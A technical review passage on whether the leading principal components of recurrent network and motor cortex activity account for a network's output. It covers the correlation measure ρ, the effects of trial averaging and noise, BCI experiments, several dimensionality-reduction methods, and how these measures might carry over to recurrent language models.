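The smallest components can dominate this sum. Suppose that 90% of the output comes from a PC with half of the activity's variance, and the other 10% comes from a PC with 0.05% of it. Then ρ is only 0.07, even though the larger PC alone reconstructs the output with an R² of 0.9. Regression readily produces such solutions in smooth trial averages, because using tiny components slightly improves the fit. Fitting the same regression to an unrelated signal with similar smoothness would give a fairer baseline than 1/√N.

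Schuessler and colleagues also fitted the readout to random subsets of the neurons to see how ρ changes with their number. In the cycling and reaching data, ρ fell slightly more slowly than 1/√N, the rate for oblique dynamics. In the BCI data, it fell roughly as N^(−1/4), which is between the oblique rate and the constant ρ expected of aligned dynamics. With four times as many neurons, ρ would fall by about half in the cycling and reaching data and by about 30% in the BCI data. Schuessler and colleagues regard these results as limited, because the cycling data were averages and the reaching data had too few time points for a perfect fit.

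### How averaging and noise affect the comparison

Schuessler and colleagues redefined D_fit,90 for recordings because velocity fits to some of them never reach an R² of 0.9. They counted the PCs needed to reach 90% of the R² achieved with all the neurons. For a data set with a full R² of 0.7, the target is 0.63. The resulting number shows only where the decodable part of the velocity lies among the PCs.

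Noise in single trials also increases the denominator, D_x,90, because each neuron's irregular firing adds variance in its own direction, and capturing that variance takes many PCs. For example, if 100 neurons have shared activity spread equally over five PCs, and the output draws equally on the first four, then D_fit,90 is 4, D_x,90 is 5 and the ratio is 0.8. If every neuron also has independent noise of equal size, and this noise makes up half of the total variance, fitting the output still takes four PCs, but capturing 90% of the total variance takes 80, so the ratio drops to 0.05.

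These two ratios happen to match those of the cycling data and the largest BCI sets. Much of the gap could therefore come from comparing trial averages with single trials, even if the readout relates to the shared activity in the same way in both datasets. Smoothing adds to the problem, because Schuessler and colleagues smoothed the cycling and reaching data over time but left the BCI spike counts unsmoothed, as in the original BCI experiments.

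The correlation ρ is better evidence than the ratio that BCI readouts are more aligned, because it is less vulnerable to noise in this case. Independent noise pulls ρ towards its chance value. In the example, where chance is 0.10, noise lowers ρ from 0.45 to 0.32. Noise should therefore have made the BCI data look less aligned by this measure, yet they had the highest ρ. Noise would raise ρ for the cycling data, which lie below chance, but only towards 0.10.

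The obvious remedy, analyzing all the data in the same form, is only partly possible with these recordings. The researchers in the pedaling experiment recorded their neurons one after another, so no single trial contains the whole population. Schuessler and colleagues averaged the maze data over trials, but this left only 189 data points for 162 neurons, and the results changed considerably when they used a quarter of those points.

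### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the reviews of the 2024 study with the authors' replies. One reviewer asked whether the BCI result had to come out as it did, since the experimenters choose readouts that lie along the largest PCs. Schuessler and colleagues agreed. They had expected aligned dynamics there and wanted a standard of comparison for natural movement. The BCI data thus confirm that the measures detect alignment where an experimenter has built it in, but they do not show that the brain arrived at it by learning.

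Another reviewer pointed out that D_fit,90/D_x,90 was below 1 in every data set, so reconstructing the velocity always took fewer PCs than capturing the activity. This looks aligned by the standard of the trained networks. In the cycling example, the ratio was 2/4 = 0.5 for the aligned network and 8/5 = 1.6 for the oblique one. The monkeys' ratio of 0.7–0.8 is closer to the aligned network's, although the monkeys were the original example of co-rotation.

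Schuessler and colleagues replied that they had not considered a threshold of 1 but agreed that their network results could suggest such a threshold. They withdrew their assignment of data sets to regimes and kept only the claim that BCI data are more aligned than data from natural movement. The low ratio and the low ρ in the cycling data are compatible, since a few small components can lower ρ without adding many PCs to D_fit,90. But it is unclear from these values whether motor cortex is oblique in the sense used for the trained networks.

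Co-rotation is therefore stronger evidence for obliqueness in the cycling data than either number. In the examples Russo plotted, the direction from which a muscle's activity could be read had about a tenth as much variance as each of the top two PCs. If those two PCs together carry about 35% of the variance, as they did in one monkey, a muscle direction has a little under 2%, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.13. This value is low, but no lower than in the reaching data.

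### Readouts outside the dominant activity

A BCI can also use a readout that does not lie along the dominant patterns. Monkeys can adapt within a day to a new readout inside the space of their dominant activity (the intrinsic manifold), but readouts outside it are much harder to learn. In 2019, Oby and colleagues reported that monkeys could learn these outside readouts over several days, and that new activity patterns emerged with learning. The first reviewer suggested that this experiment might already have tested the theory.

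A readout outside the manifold starts out nearly at right angles to the leading PCs, as in an untrained network. Schuessler and colleagues call the solution aligned if learning turns the leading PCs towards the readout, and oblique if those PCs hardly change but the monkey still controls the cursor well. They see signs of an intermediate result in the 2019 data, where the dominant activity turned partly towards the readout, but the published analysis did not fully characterize this result.

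The experiment also kept the readout norm the same, although this is the quantity that should matter according to the theory. Schuessler and colleagues propose varying it systematically, especially for readouts outside the manifold. As in the trained networks, a large norm should let the monkey succeed without reorganizing its dominant activity patterns, whereas a small norm should force those patterns to become more aligned with the readout.

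Varying the norm of a fixed decoder that converts motor cortex activity into cursor movement would test the theory directly in an animal. Learning shrinks the readout in the linear theory of Vastola and Rajan, but it could not do so here because the decoder is fixed. A larger norm would also magnify the effect of irregular firing on the cursor. The theory predicts that the animal would first learn roughly correct average movements and then, much more slowly, reduce the fluctuations along the readout. Solutions should also differ more between animals when the norm is large. However, a monkey's motor cortex already has established dynamics and other outputs to control, so a failure to find these effects might result from those constraints rather than an error in the theory.

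### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

*Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (2025) adds evidence that leading activity can differ from the output, though it does not report ρ. It recorded from motor cortex as animals stepped over obstacles. The dominant patterns did not resemble motor commands, which appeared to be much smaller. The largest pattern tracked the obstacle's approach and had the same amplitude whichever forelimb went over first, so it could not by itself specify the movement. This is a clearer example of decoupling than co-rotation, because the leading pattern has an identifiable role other than driving muscles.

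Alignment may also depend on the brain area. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) compared three areas while monkeys moved about in different ways. Activity in dorsal premotor cortex lay mainly in dimensions specific to each task. Activity in somatosensory cortex, and to a lesser extent in primary motor cortex, lay mostly in dimensions common to all the tasks. These shared dimensions also contained the timing of the movements. A pattern shared across tasks need not align with the muscles, so these results do not rank the areas by ρ. They suggest, however, that a single value of ρ for "motor cortex" could mix areas whose dominant activity has different functions.

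In October 2026, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, reported that activity with very little variance can predict behavior. Their method, rotational component analysis, searches for the plane in which activity circulates most consistently, whatever its share of the variance. For a plane with coordinates x₁ and x₂, measured from the center of the data, the circulation at each moment is

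j = x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁

The quantity j is positive for anticlockwise motion and negative for clockwise motion. The method adds up j over short segments of the recording and searches for the plane where the squared mean of these sums is largest relative to their variance.

The researchers first tested the method on motor cortex recordings from a reaching monkey. In single trials of one maze condition, the average rotation was 0.89 times its standard deviation across trials. An established method that searches for rotations only within the leading PCs gave a ratio of 0.05. The difference indicates that restricting an analysis to the leading PCs can hide consistent activity, even in a brain area where rotations are well known.

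They then analyzed calcium imaging, an optical measure of neural activity, from 44 regions across the surface of the cortex in 25 mice. The rotational plane they found in recordings of resting mice had 0.6% of the variance, compared with 87% for the plane of the first two PCs. In a separate task, the mice learned to pull a lever after a tone that came at a random time. The position of the activity in the rotational plane when the tone began predicted whether a mouse would respond. A shift of one standard deviation in the most favorable direction raised the fitted probability of a response by about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points in the plane of the first two PCs.

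Chen and colleagues compared this effect with the effect for 2,000 random planes, and the rotational plane ranked near the top. This test is less demanding than it appears. If two PCs contain 87% of the variance, activity along a random direction also mostly reflects those two PCs, so the random planes largely repeat the comparison with PCA. Random planes confined to low-variance directions would better test whether the rotation itself is special.

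A classifier based on the rotational plane predicted responses moderately well in recording sessions left out of the fit. Given one trial with a response and one without, it would rank them correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than a classifier based on pupil size, a common measure of arousal, so arousal as measured by the pupil does not fully explain the result.

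The 0.6% concerns activity before a movement and whether the movement will follow, which is closer to the link between low-variance activity and later decisions in the mouse premotor studies. It does not measure obliqueness, because Chen and colleagues did not estimate a readout for the lever movement and recorded from much more than motor cortex. The mouse premotor studies included stimulation of neurons, but Chen and colleagues only observed the rotation, so it could help determine the response or merely accompany another process that does.

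## What a principal-component summary can and cannot show

Researchers often report that a few principal components (PCs) capture 90% of the variance in a network's activity, then use those PCs to explain what the network does. They reason that the PCs reproduce the activity and the activity produces the output, so the PCs must also account for the output.

A principal-component summary can show that the leading components capture most of a network's activity, but not that they account for its output. Components that capture 90% of the variance reproduce the network's states with a squared error equal to 10% of the variance. However, the readout does not weight all parts of the state equally, and in an oblique network the missing 10% can contain everything that produces the output.

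### How much variance is enough

The bound R² ≥ 1 − ε/ρ², where ε is the share of variance the chosen PCs leave out, shows how much variance an analyst needs to capture at a given correlation ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Lowest possible R² with 90% of the variance | Variance that guarantees an R² of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 91.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 95.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.9% |
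| 0.044 (chance for 512 units) | 0 | 99.98% |

The usual 90% variance threshold is therefore reasonably safe in a strongly aligned network, but once ρ falls below about 0.32, it guarantees nothing about how well the retained PCs reconstruct the output. In a coupled oblique network, the leading PCs still reconstruct the output, but the analyst has to measure R² to know this. The threshold is also adequate for claims about the units' activity alone, such as that it is low-dimensional.

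Even in an aligned network, a claim about mechanism needs more evidence than a principal-component summary. In the two-mode memory chain, one PC contained almost all the activity and the output, but the activity outside that PC determined what the output would be.

### Checking a trained network

The experimenter knows the readout weights of a trained network, so they can test the inference directly. For example, a hypothetical 400-unit network that generates a sine wave might have a readout norm of 1, an output variance of 1, and a total activity variance of 400, which gives its state a typical length of 20.

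Here ρ = 1/(1 × 20) = 0.05, which equals 1/√400, so the readout overlaps with the activity no more than a random direction would. This rules out strong alignment, but it does not identify the activity that produces the output or rule out a lazy solution.

For random readout directions, ρ² averages exactly 1/N regardless of how the variance is distributed over the PCs, but individual values vary widely if a few PCs dominate. In the extreme case of a single PC, about 5% of random readouts have a ρ above 2/√N, or 0.10 for this network, so a measured value of 0.08 would be weak evidence of alignment. The proper comparison is with the distribution of ρ over a thousand random readouts.

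**Plot variance and output R² against the number of PCs.** Suppose the results are as follows.

| PCs kept | Variance captured | R² of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| 7 | 99.8% | 1.00 |

The first three PCs are enough to explain 90% of the variance in activity (D_x,90 = 3), but it takes six to fit the output to the same level (D_fit,90 = 6). A plot of the first three PCs would show 93% of the variance but almost none of the current output.

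This pattern could not have been inferred from ρ alone, because the network's readout has the same ρ as a typical random one. With a random readout, each PC contributes to the output's variance in proportion to its own variance, on average, so the two columns would rise roughly together. This network's squared readout weight is instead about 27 times smaller than the chance value of 1/400 along PC 1 and 84 times larger than that value along PC 6.

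The output can be split into contributions from the leading and trailing PCs. With the first three PCs as the leading part, the trailing part has 7% of the activity's variance but produces 95% of the output's variance, so the network is decoupled as well as oblique. Plotting both contributions over time helps because an average over the trial can hide a short period, such as the start of a movement, in which the leading part dominates.

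If the researcher pushes the state by a length of 5 along PC 1, the output jumps by only 0.05 but ends up an eighth of a cycle ahead. The same push along PC 6 makes the output jump by 2.3 and then return to its original course. The leading activity can therefore influence the timing of later output, although it has almost no direct effect on the output.

A push of length 5 is a third of a standard deviation along PC 1 but 3.5 standard deviations along PC 6, so it is much more unusual for the network along PC 6. Pushes of equal length are suitable for studying sensitivity to process noise, which has the same strength in every direction. Scaling each push to its PC's standard deviation would instead show how normal variation in that PC affects the output.

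Whether the network needs its leading activity is a separate question, which two kinds of removal can settle. Subtracting the leading part only from the output sum leaves R² at 0.95, as the split already implies. Holding the first three PCs at their average values inside the running network also removes that activity from the recurrent input. If the sine wave then disappears, the leading activity is probably necessary for generating the output, even though it contributes little to the sum. The researcher can check that the network did not fail merely because its state became abnormal by replacing the leading activity with normal activity from another trial. Holding PCs 5 to 7 fixed would complete the test. If the leading rhythm continued while the output vanished, those PCs would be transmitting the rhythm without sustaining it.

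Repeating the analysis over several training runs can show which results vary between networks. Suppose ten networks with different random starting weights all have a ρ near chance, but only eight are decoupled. Three PCs reconstruct the output well in the other two. The training procedure then reliably produces small correlations and can produce both kinds of oblique network. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often each kind occurs, since the 95% confidence interval for the decoupled share extends from 44% to 97%. The estimate also applies only to these training settings, because a different activation function or noise level could change the proportions.

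### Scaling, nonlinear readouts and overfitting

The results of PCA depend on the scale of each unit's activity. Analysts sometimes divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, or z-score it, so that a few very active units do not dominate. In the three-unit oblique network from the introduction, the units have variances of 50, 32 and 0.5. After z-scoring, each has a variance of 1, and the share of the total variance from the unit that produces the output rises from 0.6% to a third. To keep the output the same, that unit's readout weight must change from 1 to 0.71. ρ then rises from 0.078 to 0.58, which makes the network seem aligned although its behavior has not changed.

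*Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) predicts how z-scoring affects the dimension of activity, depending on whether units differ from one another or the connectivity is low-dimensional. For the theory of oblique dynamics, the original scale matters because process noise enters every unit equally on that scale. Z-scoring would make the noise larger in quiet units than in active ones. Anyone who reports ρ or a number of PCs should state which scale they used.

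PCA and ρ also have to use the same variables as the readout. Schuessler and colleagues read the output from the states, x, while Krause, Cook and colleagues read it from tanh(x) in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022). The PCs of x and tanh(x) can be very different. Suppose one unit's state alternates between 3 and 5, and another's alternates independently between −0.5 and 0.5. The first unit has 80% of the variance in x. After tanh, both of its values are close to 1, so its share falls to about 0.003%.

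Comparisons of ρ between networks must account for network size. A ρ of 0.05 is the chance value for a network of 400 units but twice the chance value for one of 1,600. Multiplying ρ by √N removes this effect for random directions.

Finally, a regression on many small PCs can fit noise. If the target is unrelated noise and the data contain P independent time points, a regression on k PCs has an expected R² of k/(P − 1). With 100 PCs and 201 independent time points, that is 0.5. Neighboring time points in a trial are usually similar, so P may be much smaller than the number of samples. Testing the fit on whole trials that the regression did not use guards against overfitting.

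When the readout is known, the researcher can skip the regression and instead project the states onto the first k PCs and apply the actual readout weights. Projections on different PCs are uncorrelated, so this gives the same R² as the best linear fit to the same noise-free data.

### Choosing directions by their relation to behavior

Several methods choose directions by their relation to behavior or task conditions. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review, describes linear discriminant analysis, which finds the axis that best separates groups of data points. The difference between the average activities of two groups approximates this axis, much like the choice direction in the mouse experiments. Partial least squares finds a small set of directions that both capture much of the variance and help predict another variable.

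These methods do not by themselves describe how activity changes over time. Preferential subspace identification (PSID), which Omid Sani and colleagues published in 2021, adds a model of the dynamics:

x_(t+1) = Ax_t + w_t

y_t = C_y x_t + v_t

z_t = C_z x_t + ε_t

Here y is the recorded neural activity, z is the behavior and x is a small set of hidden variables, not the full state of a network. The other terms are noise. The method divides x into a part relevant to the behavior and a part that is not. It finds the relevant part by projecting future behavior onto past neural activity, as *Identifying behavioral links to neural dynamics of multifiber photometry recordings* explains. It then uses any remaining hidden variables to model the rest of the activity.

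The user decides how many hidden variables to reserve for behavior. For a two-dimensional plot that preserves as much behaviorally relevant activity as possible, the documentation for ShanechiLab's *(I)PSID*, the software for the method, recommends reserving both dimensions for behavior. The resulting plot can differ greatly from a plot of the first two PCs.

Using future behavior to find directions matters for networks with a memory. In the two-mode chain, PCA would almost leave out the early mode, but a method that predicts later output from earlier activity can include it because it helps the prediction. The directions found this way still need not be the ones that cause the behavior.

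Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi (2024), in *Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics*, extended the approach to nonlinear models. Their method, DPAD, trains one recurrent network to predict behavior from past neural activity and a second to predict the neural activity that the first leaves unexplained. In simulated linear systems where only some of the hidden variables affected behavior, a linear version of DPAD with just that number of variables predicted behavior as well as the true model.

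DPAD was also tested on recordings from four monkeys, each performing a different movement task. It predicted behavior more accurately than a similar nonlinear model trained only to predict neural activity, and it predicted neural activity at least as well. This is direct evidence that a summary chosen only for its fit to neural activity can lose information about behavior. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a related method for brain areas with measured inputs, also starts from the observation that most neural variance may be irrelevant to the behavior being studied.

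Using DPAD, Sani and colleagues could confine most of the nonlinearity in these recordings to the step from the hidden variables to behavior. But as in the three-unit example, a nonlinear decoder can succeed using activity that the actual readout does not use, so a high DPAD score does not identify the readout.

### Fitting a smaller circuit

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) replaced a large network trained on a context-dependent decision task with a small recurrent one whose nodes represent task variables. The small network, or latent circuit, must reproduce both the large network's activity and the task output. Its connections suggest a mechanism, which Langdon and Engel tested by changing the corresponding connections in the large network. The changes had the predicted effects on behavior.

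Tolmachev and Engel fitted circuits with eight nodes to the ten best networks of each of their six types. They minimized

⟨‖o − w_out x‖²⟩ + λ_emb⟨‖Qx − y‖²⟩ + a penalty on large weights

where x is now the activity of the circuit, o is the required output and y is the large network's activity. The matrix Q places the circuit's activity in the larger space, and λ_emb sets the importance of matching it. Because the loss is not convex, they fitted each circuit from at least 30 random starting points and kept the best result.

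The circuits reproduced 95–97% of the variance in the output but only 71–92% of the variance in the activity, so they could match the output well without matching the activity equally well. The high output score is partly a result of the method, because each circuit has its own output weights and is trained to solve the task. The score does not show that the large network's output comes from the same activity. The predictions about changed connections and unfamiliar inputs are better evidence for that.

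The activity scores also do not measure alignment. The circuits reproduced the activity of the tanh networks best, at 89–92%, although these networks tended to be the most oblique.

Even this method begins with PCA. Tolmachev and Engel reduced the activity to 30 PCs, which captured more than 99% of the variance in every network. But in a network of 100 units with ρ at the chance value of 0.1, keeping 99% of the variance doesn't guarantee that any of the output is kept. Their networks were not strongly oblique, so this step probably lost little, but in an oblique network it could remove the activity that produces the output. Checking the output's R² before discarding any PCs would avoid the problem.

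### Choosing directions in the recurrent weights

Krause and colleagues looked for the parts of the recurrent weight matrix, W, that a network needs. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on each of two tasks, making a context-dependent decision and generating a sine wave at a required frequency. Fewer than ten principal components captured over 95% of the variance in the activity, but W was high-dimensional.

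The paper first rebuilds W from its principal components, adding them from largest to smallest. In the example networks, bringing the error down to at most four times that of the full network took 88 of the 100 components for the decision task and 86 for the sine wave. Larger components were not reliably more useful. One decision network worked with 60 components in the two conditions examined, but adding the 61st slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, which was enough to send the activity to the wrong choice in one condition.

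They then ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics. Removing a direction a (a vector of length one) from the output of W gives

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

Krause and colleagues searched at more than 100 points along the network's usual paths for the directions whose removal most changed its next state. They combined the results into an ordered list of operative dimensions. On average, 15 of these were enough to restore performance on the decision task and 29 on the sine wave task.

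For these networks, the search has a simple solution. Over a time step dt, removing a shifts the next state by a length of

(dt/τ) |a·W tanh(x)|

where τ is the units' time constant. This is largest when a points along W tanh(x), the recurrent input at that moment. Combining the directions from many points is therefore equivalent to PCA on the recurrent input, without first subtracting its average.

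Operative dimensions also rank directions by size, but by the size of the input that units receive from one another rather than of their activity. The ranking does not use the readout weights, so an input that is essential to an oblique network's output could appear late in the list if it is weak. This may be one reason why the networks needed 15 or 29 dimensions when fewer than ten captured 95% of the activity, although the two counts refer to different quantities.

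The choice of sampling points also matters. Dimensions from random points in state space worked much less well than those from the network's usual paths. In the decision task, dimensions from one context did not support good performance in the other, but dimensions from one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. Pooling all conditions could hide this division between contexts. Krause and colleagues found similar results with a network that classifies handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels, but left open whether the method extends to harder AI problems.

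### Larger recurrent models

Direct measurements of alignment in trained networks come from models of about 100 to 1,000 units on short tasks. Trials in the five main tasks of Schuessler and colleagues lasted 25 to 72 time constants, or 125 to 360 simulation steps.

Recurrent language models, including state-space models, are much larger than these trained networks. State-space models carry information from earlier text forward in a fixed-size state. None of the studies discussed here reports ρ, D_fit,90 or a comparable perturbation test for a recurrent language model, so they do not establish whether large language models have aligned or oblique dynamics.

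The inequality for R² holds for any linear readout, including one from a layer of a feedforward network. The explanation of how oblique dynamics arise is harder to extend, because it is specific to recurrent networks that must keep their activity stable under process noise during training. A large recurrent model trained without such noise could behave differently, especially if it receives new input at every step and so does not need to sustain its own activity.

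Measuring ρ in a language model would also require a different choice of output. Such a model computes a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. If their readout vectors together cover all N directions evenly, then W_out W_outᵀ = cI for some constant c, where I is the identity matrix. It follows that ‖W_outᵀX‖² = c‖X‖² and ‖W_out‖² = cN, so

ρ = 1/√N

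whatever the activity looks like. The model would seem oblique by this measure even if its leading PCs determined every score it needed for a particular task. A more informative choice would be the difference between the scores of two possible next words, which has a single readout vector.

The final readout weights often do not act directly on a model's recurrent state, because other layers lie between the state and these scores. A researcher could instead use the gradient of the score difference with respect to the state, which gives the direction in which a small change has the greatest effect. But this direction can vary with the text, so the researcher would have to measure across many passages and confirm the result with perturbations of realistic size.
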